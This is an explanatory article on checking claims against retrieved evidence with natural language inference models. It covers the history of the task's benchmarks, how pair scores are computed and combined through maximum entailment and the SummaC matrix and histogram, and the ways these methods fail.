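# Checking claims against retrieved evidence with natural language inference: maximum entailment and contradiction scores and how they fail

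## Natural language inference and the checking of claims

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text makes another true, makes it false, or does neither. The first text, which is assumed to be true, is called the premise, and the second is called the hypothesis. An NLI model is a classifier that reads such a pair and returns three probabilities, one for each of the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. Checking a claim against a document is a similar task, with the document's sentences as premises and the claim as hypothesis, so NLI models are now used in automated fact-checkers and in tools that look for unsupported statements in text written by large language models.

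In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave the crowd workers who wrote their data an example of each label. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors." It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may well be true, but the caption mentions no stick and does not give the dogs' age. Entailment has a direction. "There are animals outdoors" does not entail the caption, because the animals need not be dogs or in a field.

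### From textual entailment to FEVER

The older name for the task is recognising textual entailment, and the first public challenge on it took place in 2005. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), from the European research network PASCAL, defines one text as entailing another if people would typically infer the second from the first, using common background knowledge. This is looser than logical proof. For example, one text in the challenge data mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers counted the pair as entailment, though they conceded that he could in theory have been badly wounded in the shootout and died in 1994.

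Systems in that first challenge answered only true or false. Most got between 50 and 60 percent of the 800 test pairs right, when giving the same answer every time would have scored 50 percent. The organisers piloted a three-way judgment, with a separate label for contradiction, in 2007 and moved it into the main task in 2008, according to Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. In one of their examples of contradiction, a news report mentions "the Swedish car manufacturer Volvo" and the hypothesis is that Volvo comes from Finland. The 2009 round also had a pilot task much like claim checking, in which systems had to find every sentence in a set of documents that entailed a given hypothesis.

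These challenges supplied hundreds of examples, too few to train a neural network. SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 sentence pairs, all built from photo captions on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) followed with MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government reports, telephone calls and fiction. ESIM, a neural network near the top of the field at the time, reached 86.7% accuracy on SNLI but only 72.2% on the harder MultiNLI. Both corpora are still in use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) checks scientific claims with an NLI model trained on large general-purpose datasets that include SNLI and MultiNLI.

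SNLI and MultiNLI supply the premise, usually a single sentence, but a fact-checker has to find its premises first. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) made this task into a benchmark. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting facts from Wikipedia sentences and altering many of them. For each claim, a system must search Wikipedia, return the sentences that settle the claim, and give one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information.

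The verdicts resemble the NLI labels, but each verdict depends on all the evidence rather than on a single premise. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces the FEVER claim "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England." One Wikipedia sentence names Hugh Dancy as her husband, and another, on his page, describes him as an English actor. Together they support the claim, but neither entails it alone. About 17% of FEVER claims need evidence combined from more than one sentence.

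The annotators had trouble telling "refuted" from "not enough information". Thorne and colleagues advised them that a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. Yet Bekoulis and colleagues give a FEVER example in which the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" is labeled refuted on the basis of a sentence placing the character in American comic books. By the same reasoning, the label ought to be "not enough information", because a character can appear in both.

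The first FEVER system got 50.91% of verdicts right, and 31.87% when verdicts of supported or refuted also required correct evidence. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* that the best of 23 teams in the competition that followed reached 64.21% on the stricter measure. Most teams retrieved documents, selected sentences and then ran NLI, but they combined evidence from multiple sentences in different ways. The winners joined the sentences into one long premise, another team took a majority vote, and a third scored each sentence against the claim separately and fed the results to a small neural network.

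### The procedure in five steps

Scoring sentences separately is the approach that concerns the rest of this account. In its usual form it runs as follows.

1. Split the source into sentences. Some systems use slightly larger units: *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking citations in scientific manuscripts, cuts the cited paper into overlapping windows of three sentences, or five for causal and predictive claims.
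2. Retrieve candidates. A search component ranks the sentences by shared words or by similarity of meaning and keeps the best few. With a short source a system can skip this step and keep everything.
3. Score each candidate against the claim. The NLI model returns its three probabilities for every pair of evidence sentence and claim; these are the pair scores.
4. Aggregate. A formula, the aggregation rule, turns the pair scores into one or two numbers for the whole claim. A common rule keeps the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability, and as *Knowing When Not to Answer* notes, the two may come from different sentences.
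5. Decide. The system compares those numbers with thresholds and returns support, refute or not enough evidence.

Suppose an NLI model compares a claim with three retrieved sentences and assigns entailment probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.30, with a low probability of contradiction for each. The rule keeps the maximum, 0.85, which is above a threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is support. If retrieval had missed the second sentence, the maximum would have been 0.30 and the claim would not have been marked as supported, no matter how good the NLI model was. When Thorne and colleagues replaced parts of their pipeline with the human annotations, they found that selecting the right sentences was the hardest part of the task.

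NLI models are now used to check the output of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model fetches documents and then answers from them. *R2VC* (2026) runs an NLI model over the retrieved passages as an outside check on the generator's verdict. It combines the maximum entailment and contradiction scores with several other signals, including the average of the six highest entailment scores and a test of whether the cited passage resembles the claim. Citation checking is a second use, although *RefVerifier* shares only the early steps and leaves the verdict to a prompted language model. NLI models also score machine-written summaries. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) gathers a few relevant document sentences for each summary sentence, computes the probability that they entail it, and averages these probabilities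 over the summary.

*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) also uses NLI, to check statements about speakers' emotions against the evidence cited for them. Its NLI model and a prompted language model each agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 pairs. That is too few pairs to rule out a real difference between the two.

### Grounding and truth

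A claim is grounded in a source if the source supports it, whether or not the claim is true. For example, the claim "Volvo has its headquarters in Gothenburg" is true, but the news report about Volvo, which covers a French court ruling on a fatal accident, does not mention Gothenburg. The claim is therefore ungrounded in that report, and a checker that marks it unsupported is correct. A claim can also be grounded but false, as when a text faithfully repeats a source's mistake.

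Research on summaries is mostly about grounding. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, define a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the source entails, whether or not the source is right. In the terms of Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, a summary that adds correct background information is accurate but inconsistent. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, similarly distinguishes factual hallucination in language models, which conflicts with established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the text the model was given.

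NLI tests only whether the retrieved evidence supports or contradicts a claim. To conclude that the claim is true or false, fact-checkers also assume that the sources are reliable and reasonably complete, as FEVER does with Wikipedia. An entailment probability of 0.99 doesn't show that the page the evidence came from is reliable.

### How researchers score the checkers

Precision, recall and F1 score are recurring measures in this field. Suppose 10 of 100 summary sentences are inconsistent with their source. A checker flags 12 sentences as inconsistent, and 6 of those flags are correct. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 6/12 or 0.50. Its recall, the share of inconsistent sentences that it catches, is 6/10 or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55.

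Plain accuracy overstates how well this checker works. It classifies 6 of the 10 inconsistent sentences and 84 of the 90 consistent ones correctly, for an accuracy of 90%, but a checker that flagged nothing would also score 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes. The checker gets 60% of the inconsistent sentences and 93% of the consistent ones right, so its balanced accuracy is about 77%. A checker that flags nothing gets 0% and 100%, which average to 50%, the same as guessing.

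Precision and recall can differ widely in practice. In the FEVER competition, one team's evidence sentences had a precision of 92% and a recall of 50%, while another's had a precision of 24% and a recall of 85%. The second team finished higher, with a score of 61.58% to the first team's 57.36%. It probably benefited from the official scoring, which required one complete set of evidence and did not penalize extra sentences.

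When there are three possible verdicts, researchers compute F1 for each and average the scores. Macro-F1 counts every verdict equally, so a system that scores 0.80 on support, 0.70 on refute and 0.30 on not enough evidence gets 0.60. Weighted F1 counts each verdict by how often it occurs, so the same system gets 0.74 if 80 of 100 claims are supported and the other two verdicts have 10 each. The 88% that *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) quotes for an earlier checker of scientific claims is a weighted F1, so it is not directly comparable with a macro-F1.

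Unlike all of these measures, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not depend on where the threshold is set. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of positive cases correctly flagged against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a supported claim with an unsupported one, and the supported claim scores higher in all but the pairing of 0.4 with 0.6, so the area is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones. Three of the six hallucination detectors in Cherif's benchmark had this problem, giving higher hallucination scores to correct answers than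 to wrong ones.

### Two early failures

Two experiments around 2019 gave NLI a poor reputation as a consistency checker. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested whether NLI could pick the most correct of several summaries that a system had generated for the same news article. They scored each summary sentence by its highest entailment probability against any sentence in the article, then averaged these scores over the summary. Ranking by this score increased the share of incorrect summaries in first place from 26% to 29% on 100 test articles.

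Later papers often cite that rise, but the evidence for it is weak. Reranking replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 11 times and did the opposite 14 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The manual check used ESIM because the stronger model, based on the BERT language model, was not yet available. On a validation sample of 107 articles, reranking with BERT reduced the share of incorrect summaries from 42.1% to 28.0%, while two of the older models raised it.

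BERT's result was hardly reassuring either, since a perfect ranker would have reached zero on that sample. One article reported that a house built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. BERT gave 96% entailment to a garbled summary sentence in which the home "was built for inspection". Falke and colleagues suspected that the models leaned on shared words. When they offered a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, the best model preferred the wrong one 32.4% of the time, against 16.1% for people. (By 2023 ChatGPT did better than that human figure, according to *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023).)

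Kryściński and colleagues ran the second experiment. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, and separately on FEVER, and had each version judge whether 503 summary sentences were consistent with the news article, using the entire article as the premise. Balanced accuracy was 51.51% and 52.07% respectively, barely above guessing. Their own model, trained on about a million artificial examples made by altering sentences from news articles, reached 74.15%. They attributed the gap to the difference between the training texts and news, and to errors peculiar to summarisers. The NLI models may also have done worse because all neutral examples were dropped before training to get a two-way classifier, which left no label for a statement the article never makes.

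The long premise was probably the larger handicap. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), a model trained on MultiNLI ranked sentence pairs reasonably well, but this performance did not transfer to whole documents. Laban and colleagues also attributed the problems of the early work in general to long premises, and got much better results by going back to sentence pairs. Their explanation fits the 52% well. It does not fit the reranking result, because Falke and colleagues were already scoring one sentence at a time and taking the maximum, so the problem there was in the pair scores.

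## How a model scores one sentence against one claim

A pair score comes from one run of a neural network over an evidence sentence and a claim. The network is usually RoBERTa or DeBERTa, two successors of BERT, further trained on labeled NLI pairs. It is a cross-encoder, which means it takes both texts as a single input.

Search components often turn each text into a list of numbers separately and then compare the lists, so a system can process a document once and reuse the result for every claim. A cross-encoder can relate individual words in one text to words in the other, such as "Swedish" in a news report and "Finland" in a claim about Volvo, but it needs a new run for every pair, which takes more time. On a single graphics processor, Laban and colleagues processed about 6,200 articles a minute when they compared each whole article with its summary in one run, but only 435 when they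 scored every article sentence against every summary sentence.

### From text to probabilities

The software cuts both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence with a marker in between. The network's layers then compute a representation of each token that depends on all the other tokens in both texts. A final layer turns these representations into three raw scores, called logits, one for each label. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. *Natural Language Inference*, a guide from the Sentence Transformers software library, explains that training adjusts the network so that the correct label gets the highest logit.

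The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If E, N and C are the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction, the probability of entailment is

e = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(N) + exp(C))

The probabilities of neutral (n) and contradiction (c) have the same denominator, with exp(N) or exp(C) on top.

For example, a model might compare the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with the claim "There are animals outdoors" and produce logits of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 23.17. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

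The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If the neutral logit were 3 instead of 1, the probability of entailment would drop from 0.867 to 0.495, even though the entailment logit stayed the same.

### What follows from a sum of one

The three probabilities for a sentence-claim pair sum to one, so an entailment probability of 0.85 leaves at most 0.15 for contradiction. A single sentence therefore can't score high on both, even if it supports one half of a claim and contradicts the other.

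A low entailment probability does not imply contradiction. If entailment is at 0.03, the remaining 0.97 could be almost all contradiction or almost all neutral. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, found an example of the neutral case when they tested whether claims extracted from chatbot answers followed from their source sentences. The model returned neutral for the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998, because the sentence alone does not establish what "it" refers to. The preceding sentence established that "it" was Plankalkül, so the claim was supported.

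The label is simply whichever of the three has the highest probability, and it hides a good deal. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* keeps the probabilities for this reason: scores of 0.95 and 0.60 for entailment would both produce the label "entailment", although the first indicates much stronger support. A label can even win with less than half the total, as with 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction. (Whether a model that gives 0.95 is right 95% of the time is a separate matter, and often it is not.)

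### Models in common use

Most builders of claim checkers download an NLI model rather than train one, and the usual choices are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Sentence Transformers trained a family of models on SNLI and MultiNLI, including *nli-deberta-v3-base* and the larger *nli-deberta-v3-large*. The researcher Moritz Laurer trained *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli* on the 392,702 training pairs of MultiNLI. For *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli-fever-anli*, he added two more datasets, for a total of 763,913 pairs according to a copy of the documentation on the code-hosting site CNB. One is FEVER-NLI, which recasts FEVER's claims and evidence as NLI pairs. The other is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which people wrote hypotheses designed to fool existing models.

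Older models are also still available. Microsoft offers a DeBERTa-large model trained on MultiNLI, and Metropolitansky and Larson used a RoBERTa-large model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and ANLI.

The choice of training data affects accuracy. When Laban and colleagues scored summaries by maximum entailment with several large models, balanced accuracy was 66.6% after training on SNLI alone and 70.9% after training on MultiNLI alone. They attributed SNLI's lower score to its photo captions, which are unlike news. Adding VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset built from Wikipedia edits, to MultiNLI raised the figure to 72.1%. More data did not always help, as a model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI together got 69.9%.

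These models return their scores in different orders. The nli-deberta-v3 models give contradiction, entailment, neutral, while Laurer's give entailment, neutral, contradiction. If a developer replaces one of Laurer's models with nli-deberta-v3-base and leaves the list of labels unchanged, the program will read every contradiction as an entailment and run without an error.

### Direction

The evidence has to be the premise and the claim the hypothesis, because one sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. The documentation for *nli-deberta-v3-large* includes the pair "A man is eating pizza" and "A man eats something". The first sentence entails the second, but not the reverse, since the man could be eating soup.

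Suppose that "A man eats something" is the evidence and "A man is eating pizza" is the claim. In the right order, the pair is neutral, and the checker correctly finds no support for the claim. If the inputs are swapped, the pair becomes an entailment, and the checker reports that the evidence supports the claim. The swap therefore makes the checker accept claims that are more specific than their evidence, which are among the claims it most needs to catch. It also makes the checker reject harmless generalisations.

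Unlike entailment, contradiction is symmetric, so if one text rules out another, the second also rules out the first. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (2018) proposes a test based on this difference. If a model has learned inference, swapping the texts should leave its accuracy about the same on contradiction and neutral pairs and lower it on entailment pairs. This expectation is right for contradiction but only roughly right for neutral pairs, because a pair can be neutral in one order and an entailment in the other, as the pizza pair is.

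Some uses of NLI call for both directions. Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, used NLI models to grade machine translations and summaries. They could average the two directions when they had a human reference translation, because a good translation and the reference should entail each other. For a summary and its source, they used only the source as premise, because a summary leaves things out and need not entail the whole source. A claim need not entail all of its evidence either, so only the evidence should be the premise.

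The convention for which text comes first in the input varies. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, describe an input with the premise first, but the Hugging Face documentation for the model they released, *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, puts the hypothesis first.

### The input limit

NLI models have a maximum input length, often 512 tokens for the premise and hypothesis combined, or somewhat under 400 English words. A sentence and a claim almost never reach this limit, but a long passage or news article can easily exceed it.

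The usual code examples for these models turn on truncation, which shortens inputs that are too long. By default, the Hugging Face software removes tokens from the end of the longer text, which in claim checking is nearly always the evidence. The model still returns three probabilities, and they don't show that text is missing. If truncation removes the sentence that would have decided the claim, the model will probably return a confident "neutral". One remedy is to split long evidence into chunks and score each separately, an option in citeformer, a library for checking citations.

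Metropolitansky and Larson faced this trade-off when, after the Plankalkül problem, they added the user's question and the surrounding text to the premise. This often took the premise past 512 tokens and risked losing important context. Even so, the model's output differed from their own labels on only 12 of 80 claims, down from 32. Truncation evidently did less harm than having no context, although the model still performed poorly on claims that drew on several parts of the text.

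Long premises can also cause trouble well below the limit. Laban and colleagues describe a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is wrong. With the whole document as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis, the model gave entailment a probability of 0.91. When they scored each document sentence against each summary sentence, the entailment probability for the wrong sentence was never above 0.04.

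### Three ways to read a pair score

Many systems reduce the three probabilities to one number. They may use the entailment probability alone, subtract the contradiction probability from it, or divide it by the sum of the two. The table shows the difference and the ratio for four invented pairs.

| Pair | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
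| Clear support | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Neutral, leaning to entailment | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Neutral, leaning to contradiction | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.33 |
| Split | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

All three numbers are high for clear support. Entailment alone is correctly low for both neutral pairs, but it would be just as low for a sentence that clearly contradicts the claim. The difference separates these cases, because a contradiction would bring it close to −1, but it is near zero both when the sentence is irrelevant and when the model is split between entailment and contradiction. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which applies the same subtraction to the maximum scores for a claim, acknowledges that a value near zero can mean either missing or conflicting evidence.

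The ratio behaves differently on neutral pairs. In the second row, the model gives 97% to neutral, yet the ratio is 0.67, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. Moving one percentage point from entailment to contradiction gives the third row, where the ratio is 0.33 and indicates refutation. A pair with 2.7% entailment and 0.3% contradiction would have a ratio of 0.90, the same as a pair with 90% entailment, 10% contradiction and 0% neutral.

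The reason is that the softmax denominators cancel:

e / (e + c) = exp(E) / (exp(E) + exp(C))

The ratio does not depend on the neutral logit, so it stays the same however much probability the model assigns to neutral. In the dogs example, it is 0.98 whether the neutral logit is 1 or 3. Training also does little to make the ratio meaningful for irrelevant sentences. On a neutral training pair, the standard loss depends only on the probability of neutral, so it sets no target for how to divide the remaining probability between entailment and contradiction.

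There is still a reasonable case for the ratio. *An Experimental Study* applies it to weighted totals over five retrieved sentences because one of them may support the claim while the other four are unrelated, and the neutral probabilities of those four would outweigh the support. This works when at least one sentence is relevant to the claim. If all five look like the second row of the table and have equal weight, the totals are 0.10 and 0.05 and the ratio is again 0.67, which makes it hard to reach a verdict of "not enough evidence".

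SelfCheckGPT uses the contradiction version of this ratio, c / (e + c), to detect invented statements in a language model's answer. It draws 20 more answers to the same question, scores each sentence of the original against each new answer, and averages each sentence's scores. Manakul and colleagues note that leaving out neutral keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the ordinary contradiction probability is already in that range. Averaging over 20 answers reduces random noise in the ratio but does not remove consistent bias.

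In one example from the documentation for their released model, the premise is that Kyle Walker will remain Manchester City captain following reports about his private life, and the hypothesis is that he has a personal issue. The model outputs 0.708 for entailment and 0.292 for contradiction. Its makers trained it on all three labels and then removed the neutral output. Many readers would call this pair neutral, and perhaps the full model would too, but users can't tell from the two remaining scores. Full-model probabilities of 0.071 for entailment, 0.029 for contradiction and 0.90 for neutral would produce the same output.

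There are few direct comparisons of these readings, and the two best leave out the ratio. Laban and colleagues trained a small network to judge summaries from different combinations of the three probabilities. With their best NLI model, entailment alone gave a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, contradiction alone 72.5%, and the two together 74.0%. With two other models, using both beat entailment alone by only 0.4 and 1.0 points.

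Chen and Eger tried five formulas, including e, e − c and −c, and the best one depended on the task. Entailment averaged over both directions worked well for translations, while −c worked best for scoring summaries against their source. The result for summaries does not carry over well to claim checking, because a statement that the source never mentions also has a low probability of contradiction. The formula −c would therefore score it almost as highly as a statement that the source supports. A checker can avoid choosing a formula at this stage by keeping entailment and contradiction as separate numbers. This loses no information, since the neutral probability is whatever remains.

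## Taking the highest entailment score across the evidence

A checker scores every evidence sentence against a claim and usually takes the highest entailment probability as the overall score, called the maximum entailment score. The justification is that if one sentence in a document entails a claim, the whole document does too, so the checker only has to find one such sentence.

If every pair score were 0 or 1, the maximum would be 1 when at least one sentence entailed the claim and 0 otherwise. Real scores fall in between, so the maximum is a graded version of this test. Sentences that score near zero don't lower it, so an article that supports the claim in one sentence can still score high when its other forty sentences discuss other things. The maximum also comes from a specific sentence, which a reader can look up to check the verdict.

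### What the maximum takes for granted

The method assumes that one sentence can be enough to support the claim. When the evidence is split between two sentences, as with Claire Danes and her English husband, the maximum score can be low even though the document supports the claim.

Taking the maximum also assumes that the pair scores are right. If the model wrongly gives 0.97 to an irrelevant sentence, the claim gets 0.97 even if forty other sentences correctly score near zero, so one bad score can decide the verdict. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a fact-checker that takes the highest entailment score over windows of three sentences, but only to supplement another method, on the grounds that NLI run over an open pool of evidence cannot tell real support from matching words. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that a maximum can also make training unstable because it gives all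 the credit to one item. Most claim checkers avoid this problem because they use an already trained NLI model.

Even the logical rule holds only for strict entailment, because new information can undo an everyday inference. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives the example of a group performing on a stage. A reader would naturally conclude that they are performing for an audience, but not after learning that they are at a rehearsal. If an NLI model counted the natural conclusion as entailed, the claim would get a high maximum entailment score, and the sentence about the rehearsal could not lower it.

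How often this happens depends on how strictly a model's training data use the entailment label. Researchers treat such cases as a separate task, defeasible NLI. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, when the original premise and hypothesis are neutral to each other. A model trained to that standard would label the stage pair neutral, and the maximum entailment score would stay low. The PASCAL definition of entailment is based on what people would typically infer, so it leaves more room for the error.

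### The SummaC matrix

The best-known use of the maximum is SummaC, the method that Laban and colleagues built to detect inconsistent summaries. It splits both the document and the summary into sentences and runs the NLI model on every combination. The entailment probabilities form a matrix with one row for each document sentence and one column for each summary sentence. For the four-sentence document and three-sentence summary mentioned earlier, the matrix is:

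| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

Each column is a small claim-checking problem, with the summary sentence as the claim. SummaC takes the maximum of each column and then averages the maxima. If E(i, j) is the entailment probability that document sentence i gives summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is

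score = (1/N) × Σ over j of [max over i of E(i, j)]

The average of the three sentence scores is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3, or 0.67. Without the third sentence, which is wrong, it would be 0.985. Scoring the whole document against the whole summary in one run gave 0.91 and did not show where the error was.

Averaging over the summary can hide a low-scoring sentence, however. In a summary of ten sentences, nine with a maximum of 0.985 and one with 0.04, the average would be 0.89, almost as high as the misleading 0.91. Taking the lowest column maximum instead would give 0.04 for both the short summary and the long one. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the average got a balanced accuracy of 72.1%, against 68.8% for the lowest maximum. The lowest maximum may seem the better rule because one false sentence makes a summary inconsistent, but it also lets a single wrongly low score mark a good summary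 as inconsistent. Someone checking separate claims can avoid the choice by reporting every column maximum.

An example in Laban and colleagues' software documentation shows how one bad sentence affects the score of a real summary. The source document describes strange shapes at a site on Mars that might be glaciers. A two-sentence summary of it scores 0.877, but adding a third sentence, which says the site is ideal for future missions, lowers the score to 0.582. Since the summary's score is the average of its sentence scores, the third sentence must have scored about −0.01. A probability can't be negative, but the software, unlike the published description, subtracts contradiction from entailment by default. A copy of the code in the software library RL4LMs confirms that it takes the highest entailment and the highest contradiction in each column and subtracts the contradiction from the entailment.

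### Replacing the maximum with a histogram

Laban and colleagues worried that the maximum depends too much on extreme values, which may be outliers or mistakes by the NLI model. Their trained variant uses all the scores in a column, counting how many fall into each of several equal-width bins. With five bins, the column for summary sentence 1 (0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00) becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The column for summary sentence 3 becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0.

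A small network layer then multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds up the results to score the summary sentence. The summary's score is again the average of its sentence scores. The actual system uses 50 bins, because accuracy stopped improving with more. The layer has so few weights that 10,000 of the artificial examples from Kryściński and colleagues were enough to train it, and the NLI model stayed unchanged.

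Unlike the maximum, the histogram can distinguish a column with one high score from a column with several. But it is harder to interpret, because no single document sentence accounts for the result. The result may also depend on the document's length, because the bins hold counts rather than proportions. A long article puts more scores into the lowest bin, and unless that bin's weight is zero, the extra irrelevant sentences change the total.

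### How much the splitting helped

Laban and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets of news summaries that people had judged for consistency. Whole-document NLI averaged 61.3% balanced accuracy, the maximum 72.1% and the histogram 74.4%. QuestEval, the best method without NLI, averaged 69.4%. It generates questions and compares the answers from the summary with those from the document. These 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest.

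The rise from 61.3% to 72.1% looks like the benefit of splitting the text, but the two results came from different NLI models. The whole-document baseline used a model trained on MultiNLI, while the maximum used one trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC. A separate experiment varied the size of the text units while keeping the model fixed:

| Document units | Summary units | MultiNLI: maximum | MultiNLI: histogram | MultiNLI + VitaminC: maximum | MultiNLI + VitaminC: histogram |
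| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole | Whole | 56.4 | – | 72.1 | – |
| Whole | Sentence | 57.4 | – | 73.1 | – |
| Paragraph | Whole | 59.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 71.2 |
| Paragraph | Sentence | 65.2 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Two sentences | Whole | 64.0 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 71.3 |
| Two sentences | Sentence | 71.2 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.7 |
| Sentence | Whole | 58.7 | 61.1 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| Sentence | Sentence | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 74.4 |

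Splitting both texts into sentences raised the MultiNLI model's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. The model also trained on VitaminC scored 72.1% with or without this splitting. Its best result with the maximum, 73.1%, came from splitting only the summary. Small document units did worst when the summary stayed whole, which makes sense because one sentence will rarely entail an entire summary.

Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence on the model in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*. With summaries split into sentences, the VitaminC-trained model scored 76.4% with the whole document as the premise, even though the software cut documents off at 500 tokens, and 75.1% with single document sentences. A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI scored only 58.8% with the whole document, against 74.3% with single sentences. Sentence-by-sentence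 scoring is therefore the safer default for an untested NLI model, but it isn't always the most accurate.

Scoring each pair of sentences separately is also slower. The articles in the speed test had 33 sentences on average, so a three-sentence summary needs about 100 runs of the model instead of one. Because each run is short, throughput fell by a factor of only 14, to the 435 articles a minute mentioned earlier. Computing the histogram as well reduced it only to 433. QuestEval processed about 23 articles a minute.

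### The NLI model matters more than the rule

Laban and colleagues also tested the same method with different NLI models. "Base" and "large" refer to the size of the network, and the model in the first row uses a design that predates BERT.

| NLI model | Training data | Maximum | Histogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 56.9 | 56.4 |
| Base | SNLI | 66.6 | 64.0 |
| Base | MultiNLI | 69.5 | 69.8 |
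| Base | MultiNLI + VitaminC | 67.9 | 71.2 |
| Large | SNLI | 66.6 | 62.4 |
| Large | SNLI + MultiNLI + ANLI | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| Large | VitaminC | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| Large | MultiNLI | 70.9 | 73.0 |
| Large | MultiNLI + VitaminC | 72.1 | 74.4 |

Accuracy with the maximum ranged from 56.9% to 72.1%. Switching to the histogram raised it by at most 3.3 points, and lowered it for all three models trained only on SNLI. The old design's poor result also helps explain why the reranking experiment by Falke and colleagues failed, since it relied on a model of that generation.

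Even the histogram's modest advantage is uncertain. When Glover and colleagues repeated the test with the same NLI model, the maximum of entailment alone scored 75.1%, higher than the 74.4% published for the histogram. Entailment minus contradiction scored 69.0%. Neither matches the 72.1% published for the maximum, and Glover and colleagues attribute this to how the thresholds were tuned. They tuned theirs on separate validation data, whereas Laban and colleagues confirmed to them that the thresholds for the published maximum results were tuned on the test data.

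Tuning on the test data should raise a result rather than lower it, so the published figure looks more like the result of the software's default, which subtracts the contradiction score from the entailment score, than of entailment alone. If so, the original comparison was between a histogram of entailment scores and a maximum that also included contradiction, and the histogram may have scored higher partly because it left contradiction out.

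### Whether contradiction adds anything

The earlier test of label choice, in which adding contradiction to entailment made little difference, used the histogram variant. With two of the three NLI models tested, contradiction alone did exactly as well as entailment alone, at 72.6% for the MultiNLI model and 69.2% for the one trained with ANLI. Contradiction scores evidently carry information about consistency, but entailment scores already provide most of it.

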